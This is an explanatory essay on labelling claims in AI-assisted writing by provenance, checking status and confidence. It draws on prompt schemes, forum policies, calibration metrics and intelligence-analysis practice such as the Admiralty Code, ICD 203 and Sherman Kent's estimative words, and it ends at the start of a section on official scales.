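# Inline confidence and provenance labels in AI-assisted research writing

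## What claim labels are and the argument for using them

A claim label is a short tag that shows how one statement in a text came about, whether anyone has checked it, or how likely it is to be true. Some people who draft research documents with AI use these labels because a language model writes guesses and findings in the same fluent tone, and readers often cannot tell the two apart from the prose alone. People disagree about whether the labels help readers believe each claim as much as it deserves or mainly make a document look checked.

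A provenance label, such as "measured" or "inferred", shows where a statement came from. A checking label, such as "verified" or "unverified", shows whether anyone has tested it. A confidence label shows how strongly the writer believes it, in words or as a percentage. The labeller is whoever assigns the labels, and may be the AI that wrote the draft, a second program or a person.

Here is an invented passage about a database index, a structure that lets a database find records without reading all of them:

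> [measured] The new index cut median query time from 420 to 310 ms. [inferred] The gain comes from fewer disk reads. [unverified] A 2024 paper reports a similar gain. The index needs no extra memory.

A reader who trusts the tags will rely on the two timings, treat the disk reads as a likely but untested explanation, and look up the 2024 paper before citing it. The claim about memory has no tag, so the reader can't tell whether the writer found it too obvious to need one or nobody ever looked at memory use.

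### Schemes in use

The most copied scheme is probably the "Reality Filter", a block of text that users paste into ChatGPT's custom instructions, the settings that apply to every conversation. It has spread through newsletters and personal notes; *À ajouter dans les custom instructions*, a French user's page of settings to add, includes a copy in English. The prompt tells the model to begin any sentence of unverified content with [Inference], [Speculation] or [Unverified]. It also requires a label on any claim that uses words such as "guarantee", "prevent" or "eliminates", unless the claim has a source. But if any part of an answer is unverified, the model must label the entire answer, which undermines the sentence-level labels. The query passage would get a single warning covering both the measured times and the paper nobody looked up.

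*The Dangerous Fiction of the AI Reality Filter* grants that the prompt sometimes works, but argues that working sometimes is not good enough. A more basic problem is that the prompt gives the model no new evidence. The same model that wrote a doubtful sentence also labels it, so the labels can be no better than the model's sense of its own reliability.

In other schemes, the person editing the draft labels the claims. *The Uncertainty Label Protocol for AI-Assisted Posts* (March 2026) has four tags: FACT (in full, "verified fact") for a statement that a credible source directly supports, INFERENCE for a conclusion drawn from facts, HYPOTHESIS for a tentative explanation or prediction, and OPINION for a value judgement. In a twelve-minute routine, the editor writes the core argument, tags every non-trivial claim, finds a source for each FACT or downgrades it, and then matches the wording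 to the tags. A fact may take "is" or "shows", an inference "suggests", and a hypothesis "may" or "could". The published post can omit the tags if the wording keeps these distinctions visible. The protocol's promised benefits are fewer corrections and faster revision, but it reports no trial. Its only estimate of the benefit, 20–30% fewer revision rounds in small teams, appears in a sample sentence tagged HYPOTHESIS.

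Programmers have a version of claim labels for code review, where one person or AI agent comments on another's changes. *Label Speculation as Inferred or Unknown* has reviewers mark their claims as observed, inferred, assumed or unknown. In its example, a reviewer writes "this cannot happen" but means only "I did not find a caller", a caller being another part of the program that triggers the code. Without a label, the next reader may mistake a failed search for proof, and the whole project may come to believe the guess. Under the rule, reviewers mark uncertainty only where it would change a decision, a test plan or a risk. This keeps the notes readable but leaves many claims unlabelled.

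Some tools have these labels built in. Graphify, a program that maps a folder of code and documents for AI coding assistants, marks relationships between items as EXTRACTED, INFERRED or AMBIGUOUS, and its makers promise users that they "always know what was found vs guessed". *Research Standards for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026), a set of research notes produced with Claude Opus 4.6, uses confidence labels. It gives each of twelve claims a verdict in the style of intelligence analysis, after a logged search and a comparison of rival hypotheses. One claim, about the contents of an American intelligence directive, is rated "Likely", with a note that its structure is correct and some of its labels are imprecise, so it isn't obvious what "Likely" refers to.

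In all of these schemes the reader has to take the labeller's word. Stricter schemes require evidence for the label that another person can inspect. Abulafia's *Agents*, the standing instructions for a team of AI research agents, allows "verified", "unverified", "blocked" and "inferred" only where they match the underlying evidence. If an agent writes "verified", "confirmed" or "checked", the files must record what it checked and how. In *Credible claims*, pedrohcgs asks for a similar record for every claim that AI-assisted academic work will support. The record lists the supporting data or proof, anything the researcher changed after seeing the results, the checks still open, and who decided what the paper could report. When the evidence falls short, the researcher can label the claim, repair the work, narrow the wording, seek more review or decline to report the claim.

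Two projects use a program to check the link between claim and evidence. The policy *Evidence for scientific and operational claims*, from a scientific software project, requires each claim to carry either an inline marker pointing to a registry entry or a conspicuous UNVERIFIED flag. An automatic checker confirms that the evidence exists, and for numerical claims the policy also requires that the test or file measure the quantity in question. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an AI research system that links each sentence containing a number to the line of the experiment log it came from. A verifier compares the two and accepts a difference of up to 5%. Across 15 papers, it extracted 639 numerical claims and passed 627 (98.1%). Most of the twelve failures were parsing mistakes, such as reading "80GB GPU" as a result, and manual inspection found at most two to four real mismatches.

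That rate is impressive, but the question is narrow. Such a verifier could confirm the 420 and the 310 in the query passage, but it would skip the claims about disk reads and memory because they contain no figures.

### The older habit of epistemic status notes

Writers labeled their texts with degrees of belief well before AI drafted any of them. In *Epistemic State*, the blogger muflax (2011) explained the markers on a personal site as a way to keep old essays online without seeming to still endorse them. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern borrowed the idea and replaced most of the markers with a scale of estimative words, from "certain" through "likely" and "possible" to "impossible". *Belief*, a page on a third personal site that adopted the practice, reproduces Gwern's account and adds that publishing something implies one believes it, so a tag that cancels this implication makes it easier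 to publish loosely held ideas.

From there the habit spread to the blogger Scott Alexander and to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, usually as a line reading "Epistemic status:" at the top of a post. People also began to use it less strictly. When Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed a standard field for these notes on LessWrong, a commenter called quanticle replied that they were originally meant to let readers compare levels of confidence quickly, but that free text had led authors to use them to show how witty and subversive they were. Quanticle mostly ignored the notes. Raemon agreed that joke statuses had multiplied over the previous year.

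The disagreement in the comments also applies to later schemes. Raemon wanted authors to choose among "exploratory", "my best guess" and "authoritative", and optionally add a remark. Vladimir Nesov objected that fixed options lose nuance, as in a multiple-choice test where every answer is slightly wrong. Quanticle answered that this loss hurts the writer but helps the reader, who gains fixed points of comparison. Adam Zerner thought that even a status as minimal as "casual" told him something about how much research lay behind a post. Said Achmiz countered that readers need a shared culture to interpret such hints, and many lack it. Someone also asked whether anyone had tried the three options on a sample of existing posts, but nobody had.

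*Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018) also defends the notes as honest and useful, and they may be. But its writer began using them as a hack, to publish half-baked ideas that would otherwise have stayed private, and was amused to receive a lot of praise for it. This suggests that a note admitting low effort can also earn its author credit.

A status note covers a whole post, but the claims in a post can differ in how well they are supported. A closer precedent for claim labels is Muehlhauser's 2017 guide to "reasoning transparency", written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Muehlhauser asks analysts to state, for each major claim, how confident they are and what kind of support they have. That support can range from careful study of research the analyst feels qualified to assess, to shallow skimming, to a source the analyst can no longer remember.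 Muehlhauser's own report on insomnia uses the phrase "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which serves the same purpose as the label [unverified], to introduce the claim that a cheap measure of sleep agrees well with the laboratory standard.

Muehlhauser wrote of one set of predictions that readers should not assume his stated probabilities were accurate. He gave them to make clear what he was claiming and on what basis. He also thought that documenting every claim in full, as in a charity review with 125 endnotes, is not worth the effort for most analysts. This is why the practice is restricted to major claims, which again leaves the minor ones unmarked.

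### Labels for who wrote the text

Claim labels are easy to confuse with authorship labels, which disclose that AI wrote all or part of a text. Two forums introduced rules on authorship in 2026, and the details show that the two kinds of label are very different.

In March 2026 LessWrong's moderators announced, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, that text from a large language model must go into a visually distinct block whose header names the model. The rule covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then revised it, and human text that a model substantially edited. It exempts light editing and human prose whose facts, arguments and examples came from research with AI help. For example, if a model supplied the 2024 paper in the query passage and a person wrote the sentence about it, the sentence would need no block, even if the paper did not exist.

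This is deliberate, because the rule has another purpose. The moderators regard a post as testimony, so a reader should be able to ask the author "why are you so confident in this?" and get an answer from someone who holds the belief. Some writers objected in the comments that they edit AI drafts closely and stand behind every sentence, and one suggested a scale of AI involvement instead of a yes-or-no mark. A moderator replied that labeling a post as half AI-written would do almost nothing to preserve testimony.

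Under a rule of 7 May 2026, the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, asked authors to declare AI writing at the top of a post. The moderators had abandoned this approach by 3 July. Tremlett and Francis (2026) explain in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that some authors added disclosures the rule did not require, while others posted low-effort AI text under a notice claiming that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. Self-labelling thus produced both unnecessary disclosures and misleading ones, even though every author knew how they had used AI. The forum now runs each post through the detection program Pangram and shows either no label or one of three, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written". It can use a detector because AI writing leaves traces in the prose. The prose doesn't show whether anyone really timed a query at 310 ms, so a program would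 need access to the records to check that.

Brad West, a commenter on the Tremlett and Francis policy, raised the most relevant objection, that a person can defer to mistaken AI research and write it up in their own words, while an AI can draft sentences whose reasoning a person has checked thoroughly. Nick Laing replied that he cares about knowing whether he is talking with a human, and trusts the forum's votes to sort good research from bad. Both can be right, since they want different things from a label. An example from the newsletter platform Substack illustrates West's point. A writer for African Tech Roundup ran the platform's new scan, also built on Pangram, on an article for which AI tools had transcribed the interviews and helped with the research and fact-checking. The scan labeled it "Fully Human-Written", which was correct by the writer's own standard but doesn't show whether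 the article's facts are accurate. Because authorship labels don't measure accuracy, experiments on how they affect trust are only indirect evidence about claim labels.

### Calibration and discrimination

Labels are meant to help readers believe each claim as much as it deserves. To assess how well they do this, researchers distinguish calibration from discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) separates knowing one's average error rate from knowing which particular answers are wrong.

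Suppose a labeller rates ten claims, seven true and three false. Giving every claim 70% is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of them are true, but it doesn't help a reader find the three false ones. If the labeller instead gives each true claim 90% and each false claim 80%, discrimination is perfect, because every true claim ranks above every false one. Calibration is then very poor, because all the claims labelled 80% are false.

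Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the average gap between stated confidence and the share of claims that are true, with claims grouped by stated confidence and each group weighted by its size. The labeller who says 70% throughout scores 0. The other has a gap of 10 points on seven claims and 80 points on three, for a weighted average of 31 points, or 0.31.

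The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half a win, the labeller who says 70% throughout gets 0.5 and the other gets 1. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the ranking. A badly overconfident labeller can therefore have an excellent AUROC.

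Calibration error can't be calculated for tags like "verified" until someone assigns them percentages. But the tags are ordered, which is enough to measure discrimination, or how well they separate true claims from false ones. Suppose a labeller tags six of the ten claims "verified", five of them true, and the other four "unverified", two of them true. Pairing each true claim with each false one gives 21 pairs. The true claim has the better tag in ten pairs and the worse tag in two, and the other nine are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 14.5 out of 21, or about 0.69. These tags are better than chance, but a reader who trusted every "verified" tag would still accept one false claim among the six.

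All of this describes the labeller, but labelling is meant to improve the reader's beliefs. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) also applies both measures to readers, and compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. A label can score well on both measures and still fail to close the gap between the model and its readers on either one.

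### The argument in five premises

The case for labels starts from the reader's limited time. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that tracing which sentence of an AI-written report rests on which passage takes much more effort than reading the report. Without help, a reader has to treat all sentences alike, and *The Uncertainty Label Protocol for AI-Assisted Posts* predicts that such readers will distrust everything or overtrust everything. Labels are meant to let readers trust what the labeller has marked as solid and spend their checking time on the rest. If this fails, the likely result is false reassurance, where labels increase trust in a text without a matching gain in its reliability.

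The promise seems to depend on five premises. None of the schemes above states all five, and the query passage shows what each one requires.

1. The labels have a definite meaning. [measured] has to pick out some fact about the 420 and the 310, for instance that someone timed this index and got those figures. If it could equally cover a figure copied from another run, it settles little.

2. Readers take the labels as the labeller intended. A labeller may use [inferred] for a plausible guess. A reader who understands it as "deduced from the data" will give the disk-read explanation more weight than it can bear.

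3. The labeller applies the labels correctly. A wrong [measured] is worse than no tag, because it directs the reader's checking away from the very claim that needs it.

4. Readers respond in the right places. They should become warier of the 2024 paper and no warier of the timings. If [unverified] makes them doubt the whole passage equally, or if they skip the tags, labelling has not improved their judgement of any single claim.

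5. Claims without a label gain no undeserved credit. The reader has just watched the writer flag a guess and an unread paper, and may conclude that a writer this careful would have flagged the memory claim too, had there been any doubt about it. Perhaps nobody has ever checked it.

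## Origin, checking and confidence as separate questions

The first premise is that labels have a definite meaning. The common ones mostly do on their own, but problems arise when a labeller has to pick one from a list that includes "measured", "unverified" and "90% sure". These labels describe, respectively, where a claim came from, whether it has been checked and how likely it is to be true, and knowing one of these doesn't settle the other two.

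A claim can be correctly labelled "measured" and still be wrong, even after a repeat measurement. For example, a student weighs a powder twice on a balance that nobody zeroed and reads 5.2 grams both times, but the powder actually weighs 5.0 grams.

An inferred claim can be more certain than a measured one. Suppose the organisers of a conference announce that at least two of the 367 people attending share a birthday. They haven't asked anyone for a date of birth, so the claim is inferred and unchecked, but it is certain because there are only 366 possible birthdays. A reader who treats "inferred" as a lower grade than "measured" will trust the powder measurement more than this claim.

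"Verified" has a different weakness, since a sentence can match its source and still be wrong. A writer might give a river's length as 640 km and cite an atlas, and a colleague might find 640 in the atlas and tag the sentence "verified". If the atlas has a misprint and the river is 460 km long, the colleague still did the check properly. The check established that the sentence matches the atlas, but most readers want to know how long the river is.

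The most common awkward case is probably a claim that is both measured and unverified. For example, someone timed a chemical reaction and recorded 14 seconds, but nobody else has repeated the timing or looked at the notebook. If the scheme allows only one tag, choosing "measured" hides the missing check, while choosing "unverified" makes a real observation look like hearsay.

A short list of mutually exclusive tags can't express such cases. Even a coarse scheme with three origins (measured, inferred, taken from a source), two states of checking and three grades of likelihood has 18 combinations. A list of 18 tags would cover them, but the labeller would still have to answer all three questions to choose one. With only four tags, the labeller has to decide which question matters most for each sentence, and the reader doesn't learn which one the labeller chose.

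Several schemes for AI-assisted writing present overlapping labels as alternatives. The Reality Filter offers "Inference", "Speculation" and "Unverified", although an inference is usually unverified too. Abulafia's instructions for AI research agents offer "verified" and "inferred", so an agent that infers a result and later confirms it could justify either label. Two careful labellers can therefore agree on every fact about a claim and still label it differently.

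### The Admiralty Code

Intelligence services have graded reports on two scales for decades. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the best-known system, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. Each report gets a letter for its source and a digit for its content.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Digit | Credibility of the information |
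|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Raters are supposed to choose the letter and the digit independently. Samet (1975) explains in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* that in the US Army's version, the letter is an estimate of how often the source's reports turn out to be true. The digit, which the Army called "accuracy", is an estimate of the chance that this report is true, given everything else known. An implausible report from a trusted agent can therefore be rated A5, and a well-confirmed report from a habitual liar can be rated E1. Raters use F when they cannot judge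 the source and 6 when they cannot judge the report, which is different from judging a report to be probably false.

Even so, the digits mix checks ("confirmed by other sources") with likelihoods ("probably true", "improbable"). Samet asks how a rater should score a highly improbable item that a few sources all report, confirming each other. The item deserves a 1 for the check and perhaps a 5 for the likelihood.

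Raters rarely assign the letter and the digit independently. Samet describes an Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports carried ratings. Of the rated reports, 87% had a letter and digit of the same rank, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were rated B2. Some of this clustering is legitimate, since good sources tend to send true reports. But a code shared by three-quarters of the rated reports can't do much to help a reader choose between them. In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's official digit about half the time, and with its letter much less often. A flow diagram of simple questions to guide their ratings made no difference.

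Samet studied how 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the codes. The captains did the same set of tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task they saw half of a rating and estimated how likely each value of the missing half was. Ten treated the two halves as independent, as the Army manual required. The other 27 expected the letter and digit to match.

In another task, the captains compared 100 pairs of reports. In each pair, one report had a better-rated source and the other had better-rated information. They favored the report with better-rated information in 72% of cases in the first session and 78% in the second. When they assigned probabilities to the codes, a drop of one grade in accuracy had about the same effect as a drop of two grades in reliability. On average, they gave an E1 report about a 75% chance of being true and an A5 report less than 40%.

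Individual captains varied widely around these averages, giving probabilities from 0.40 to 0.80 for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". They were also sometimes inconsistent across tasks. In about a third of the comparisons, a captain picked one report as more likely to be true but gave its code a probability no higher than they gave the other report's code. When asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they couldn't truly judge reliability and accuracy separately.

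Samet proposed replacing the pair with a single number for the chance that a report is true, while keeping a running record of each source's reliability for other purposes. That would remove much of the ambiguity. But if a source later turns out to be a double agent, readers who have only "70%" and not the record can't tell which reports to reconsider. Readers of a research document have the same problem when an instrument or dataset turns out to be faulty. This seems to be the best argument for giving a claim's origin its own label.

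More recently, researchers examined whether people struggle when the two halves of a code conflict. Seventy-four intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, each judged six codes with no report attached, using sliders from 0 to 100. The codes were the two extreme matches (A1 and E5), the two extreme clashes (A5 and E1), and two milder mismatches (either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3). For each code, the analysts rated how likely information with that code was to be accurate, how informative and trustworthy it would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question except the one on trustworthiness twice, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's answers were. In a second experiment, 175 Canadians and Americans from an online panel did the same tasks. Only 13% had come across the scales before.

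Analysts and non-experts both gave higher ratings when the letter for the source or the digit for the information was better, and a better digit helped more when the source was reliable. The letter had its largest effect on trustworthiness, and the digit on accuracy. Three pairs of labels compared a good source with poor information to a poor source with good information. The analysts judged E1 more accurate than A5 but showed no such preference in the two milder pairs, and the non-experts showed none in any pair. For trustworthiness, the analysts favoured the better source in all three pairs and the non-experts in two, although the question was about the information and not the source. The ranking of two-part labels can therefore depend on whether people are asked about accuracy or trustworthiness. Perceived accuracy was the only one of these judgements that consistently predicted whether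 people would use the information.

The results on conflicting codes are harder to interpret. In the new data, the analysts repeated their judgements most reliably when the letter and digit were mildly mismatched, and least reliably when they matched perfectly. The non-experts were also most reliable on the milder mismatches, though only the difference from the extreme clashes was statistically significant. Earlier work had suggested that people are more reliable when the letter and digit agree, but rescoring the earlier data, from 57 participants, produced the same pattern as the analysts' results.

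Much of this depends on the scoring rule. The old rule tended to record smaller errors for extreme answers, which matched codes attract. The new rule mildly penalises extreme answers, so it may be biased in the opposite direction. Of two comparisons that avoided this problem, one supported the original idea and the other showed no significant difference, so it is still unclear whether conflicting halves make the code less reliable. Analysts and novices behaved very similarly, which is more informative. It suggests that professional experience does little to change how people combine the scales, although only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with them.

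### Rules for finished assessments

The Admiralty Code grades raw reports. A finished assessment draws a conclusion from many of them, so it is closer to a research document. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for such assessments. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgements are conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions together.

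The tag "inferred" could cover either an assumption or a judgement based on one, and a reader should treat them differently. If someone assumes that a factory is still running and concludes that it will ship parts in May, doubts about the shipment may be doubts about whether the factory is running. Under the directive, analysts should state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and explain what it would mean for the judgement if the assumption were wrong. This demands much more than a tag, which shows that there was an inference but not what it depends on.

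The directive also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, which analysts express with a fixed set of terms from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Analytic confidence is how sound the basis for the judgement is. It depends on the supporting logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" breaks this rule, so the analyst has to write that an attack is likely and then state the confidence in a separate sentence.

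A National Intelligence University paper, which uses information up to April 2019 and was later released by ODNI (2024), traces this rule to complaints from officials who read the assessments. Senior readers' questions showed that they were confused when a sentence gave both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance telling writers of the most senior products to separate the two, and the 2015 directive extended this to all agencies.

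It didn't end the confusion. The agencies mostly agreed on three levels (low, moderate and high) but not on the criteria for assigning them. All of them gave source quality the most weight, and some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most products appear to default to "moderate", much as the Army's reports defaulted to B2. In an internal discussion, one analyst suspected that the agencies were "trying to communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

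Earlier attempts were no more successful. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried labelling judgements with a percentage for the probability that they were valid and a letter for confidence in the source material, then dropped the scheme. In 1984 a committee on weapons intelligence produced a "Confidence Level Table", but the table matched likelihood terms to ranges of probability. By 2019 the university's authors were asking readers whether the agencies should improve the guidance on confidence levels, rebuild the concept, replace it or leave it alone.

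### Three meanings of confidence

Better guidance may not be enough if the word "confidence" covers several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that it covers at least three, which can vary independently and matter for different decisions.

*Reliability of available evidence* is the extent to which a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than the analyst's prior beliefs. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled deck is one in two, a diamond one in four and an ace one in thirteen, and all three estimates are equally well founded. The same estimate can also have very different foundations. An estimate that a candidate has a 50% chance of winning may come from a rigorous study that found an even race, or from someone who has never looked into it.

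*Range of reasonable opinion* is how far sensible people could differ about the right probability. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, the head of the CIA team searching for him put the chance that he was there at 95%, while Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell replied that the counterterrorism officials had had a run of successes, whereas his own experience with the failed intelligence on Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama professed frustration with the debate. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) takes his frustration as a sign that analysts and policymakers still need better ways to express and interpret uncertainty.

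*Responsiveness to new information* is how much the estimate would change after whatever further study is practical. Any estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 is largely speculation, but another month of research is unlikely to change it. In the Abbottabad case, officials first approached Obama in autumn 2010, and he asked them to look for other ways to learn about the compound. By spring 2011 they had no feasible methods left, and the occupants might leave at any time. Waiting was no longer useful, even though the evidence still did not conclusively identify the occupants.

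Responsiveness may be the most useful of these for someone deciding which claims in a research document to check. Suppose two claims are equally doubtful, but one could be settled by opening a file and the other needs a six-month experiment. The reader should open the file first, but labels like "unverified" and "60% sure" wouldn't show which claim is easier to settle.

Friedman and Zeckhauser ran two surveys to see whether people respond to these distinctions. In the first, 223 national security professionals at the US National War College, most of them military officers, read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each scenario gave a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the compound. It then described, in random order, whether the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further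 investigation could substantially change their assessment. The officials rated on seven-point scales whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, and whether acting would be ethically problematic or hard to defend to the public.

Each of the four pieces of information affected answers to at least two of the four questions. Probability, disagreement and responsiveness had statistically significant effects on approval of the action, while reliability of evidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Support for delay was high when the analysts' estimate could still change, whether they disagreed (5.32) or not (5.19). When the estimate was unlikely to change, support was 5.01 if they disagreed and 4.31 if they didn't. The officials apparently considered first whether more work would help and, if it wouldn't, whether the analysts agreed.

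The second survey tested whether untrained people could make such judgements as well as respond to them. A thousand online workers each estimated the probability of ten political events, such as Hillary Clinton winning the 2016 election. They then rated, on five-point scales, whether they could defend each estimate with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different estimates, and whether further study could change their own. They gave all three kinds of confidence the same score only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the scores differed by at least three points.

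Random clicking could also produce such differences, so Friedman and Zeckhauser looked for patterns across questions and found them. On Clinton's chances, for example, people thought they had unusually good evidence and were unlikely to change their view, but also that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree. This consistency suggests that the distinctions mean something to people with no training in them. The judgements could still be wrong, since people can consistently overrate their own evidence.

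### How readers treat a bare confidence level

These results look better than the American agencies' experience, perhaps because the scenarios stated each aspect of confidence in a plain phrase. A reader who sees only "moderate confidence" has to guess what it refers to.

*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments on confidence terms. The first had 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second had 624. If a reader takes "likely" to mean about 70%, a low confidence level should widen the range around that figure, perhaps from 60–80% to 45–90%, and leave the middle roughly where it was. Instead, the confidence terms moved participants' estimates up or down more than they changed the width of the range. Both experts and non-experts merged likelihood with confidence. A writer who adds "low confidence" to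 admit thin evidence may therefore lead readers to think the event is less likely.

The reverse error is at least as serious. In 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant a 90% chance, or a chance of about 60% on which most analysts agreed. The two readings had very different implications for an invasion, but hardly anyone at the time discussed which was right.

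### Whether likelihood and confidence can be independent

Readers may merge likelihood and confidence because the two are connected. The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released calls them "separate but not separable". In its example, which uses two invented countries, analysts could plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have moderate confidence in this. The paper considers it nonsense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that the analysts have low confidence in this.

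An estimate near certainty leaves little room for doubt about the estimate itself. Suppose an analyst's estimate is the average of all the probabilities that might be right, each weighted by how plausible it is. If the average is 0.99, there is at most a one in ten chance that the right figure is 0.90 or lower, because any more weight there would pull the average below 0.99 even if every other candidate were 1. But with an estimate of 0.50, the analyst may be sure that 0.50 is right or may think that 0.10 and 0.90 are equally plausible.

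This objection is right about two of the three meanings. It clearly applies to the range of opinion that the analyst considers reasonable. It also applies to responsiveness, since an analyst who expects new information to pull a 99% estimate down a long way should already be giving a lower number. But it doesn't apply to the reliability of the evidence. A doctor who has run no tests and has almost no evidence about a patient can still coherently be 99% sure that the patient does not have a rare disease, because the disease is rare.

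In 2007, Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush something similar about a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. By Hayden's account, which Friedman and Zeckhauser retell, the analysts were virtually certain that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But they couldn't find the programme's other parts, such as a plant for reprocessing fuel, so Hayden could report the programme only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, which was hard to claim on a low-confidence estimate. Hayden's briefing was quite reasonable as a statement about evidence, although it was nonsense by the logic of the Sylvania example, and it apparently affected Bush's decision.

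The case also shows how ambiguous the term is. Friedman and Zeckhauser use al-Kibar as an example of certainty without reliable evidence, but later describe the evidence as more reliable than in the Abbottabad case. Both descriptions might be defensible if one concerns the weapons programme as a whole and the other the reactor. A reader given only the words "low confidence" could not tell which was meant.

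It is worth giving both a likelihood and a rating of the evidence behind it, because people often need to justify a decision to others or decide whether to wait. An American jury, for example, should not convict without concrete evidence from the prosecution, even if guilt seems very likely. Readers of a research document usually have to decide whether to rely on a claim now or look into it further, and a likelihood alone is not enough for that. They need the evidence rating most in the middle of the scale, where a 50% or 60% estimate can rest on a careful study or on nothing. Someone who has to act at once and cares only about the expected outcome arguably needs just the likelihood, since classical decision theory treats a 70% chance the same way however the analyst arrived at it.

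Finding a form that readers understand is harder. *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) tested several in experiments on decisions about overseas military operations. A table that translated the likelihood terms into numbers helped people interpret likelihood, as did a numerical range in the text. Neither helped them interpret confidence, even when the range varied with the confidence level. Telling readers where the analyst's uncertainty came from worked better. In an experiment with 510 participants, this brought their willingness to approve an operation more closely into line with the stated confidence. For claim labels, this favours a short reason over a grade. "Probably true, but from a single run that nobody has repeated" covers origin, checking and confidence in about a dozen words, and unlike "moderate confidence" it shows the reader what to check.

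## How readers understand words for probability

The second premise is that readers understand labels as the labeller intended. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on words for probability, such as "likely" and "very unlikely", because they can ask readers for a percentage and compare it with the one the writer meant.

The classic misunderstanding of a probability phrase dates from March 1951, when American intelligence agencies assessed the risk that the Soviet Union and its allies would attack Yugoslavia. They concluded in National Intelligence Estimate 29-51 that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for a few days after the report appeared.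 Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The disagreement on the board troubled Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. Its members had edited the text and agreed on a sentence without noticing that some of them expected an attack and others didn't. They would probably have noticed if they had written down a number. A person who approves an AI's "likely" tag without asking what it stands for could miss a similar disagreement.

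### Kent's scale

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to tie words to odds. They began with eleven phrases and gave each a number, but soon decided that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could justify or a reader could pick up. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five grades. Each had a midpoint and a rough margin, which work out at these ranges:

| Phrase | Approximate range |
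|---|---|
| almost certain | 87–99% |
| probable | 63–87% |
| chances about even | 40–60% |
| probably not | 20–40% |
| almost certainly not | 2–12% |

The grades leave gaps in the scale, so no phrase covers an event with a 15% chance. Kent reserved "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. He also banned modifiers, which ruled out "serious possibility".

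Some colleagues wanted the chart printed inside the back cover of every estimate, but Kent gave up on the idea. Restricting writers to five phrases would have made the prose unbearable, so writers used synonyms. "We believe" counted as "probable", for example, and "we doubt" as "probably not". A chart listing all the synonyms would have exasperated readers and needed constant revision.

Kent also had opponents who objected on principle. He called them "poets" and people like himself "mathematicians". One poet thought artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. The poets also argued that many readers are poets too, and will take away only a general impression however carefully the writer chooses the words. Kent had no good answer to this, and wrote, "I realize the truth in the above, I am not reconciled; I deplore it."

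### The official scales

ICD 203, ODNI's directive on analytic standards, now gives American intelligence agencies a common scale, with seven bands of likelihood and two permitted terms for each.

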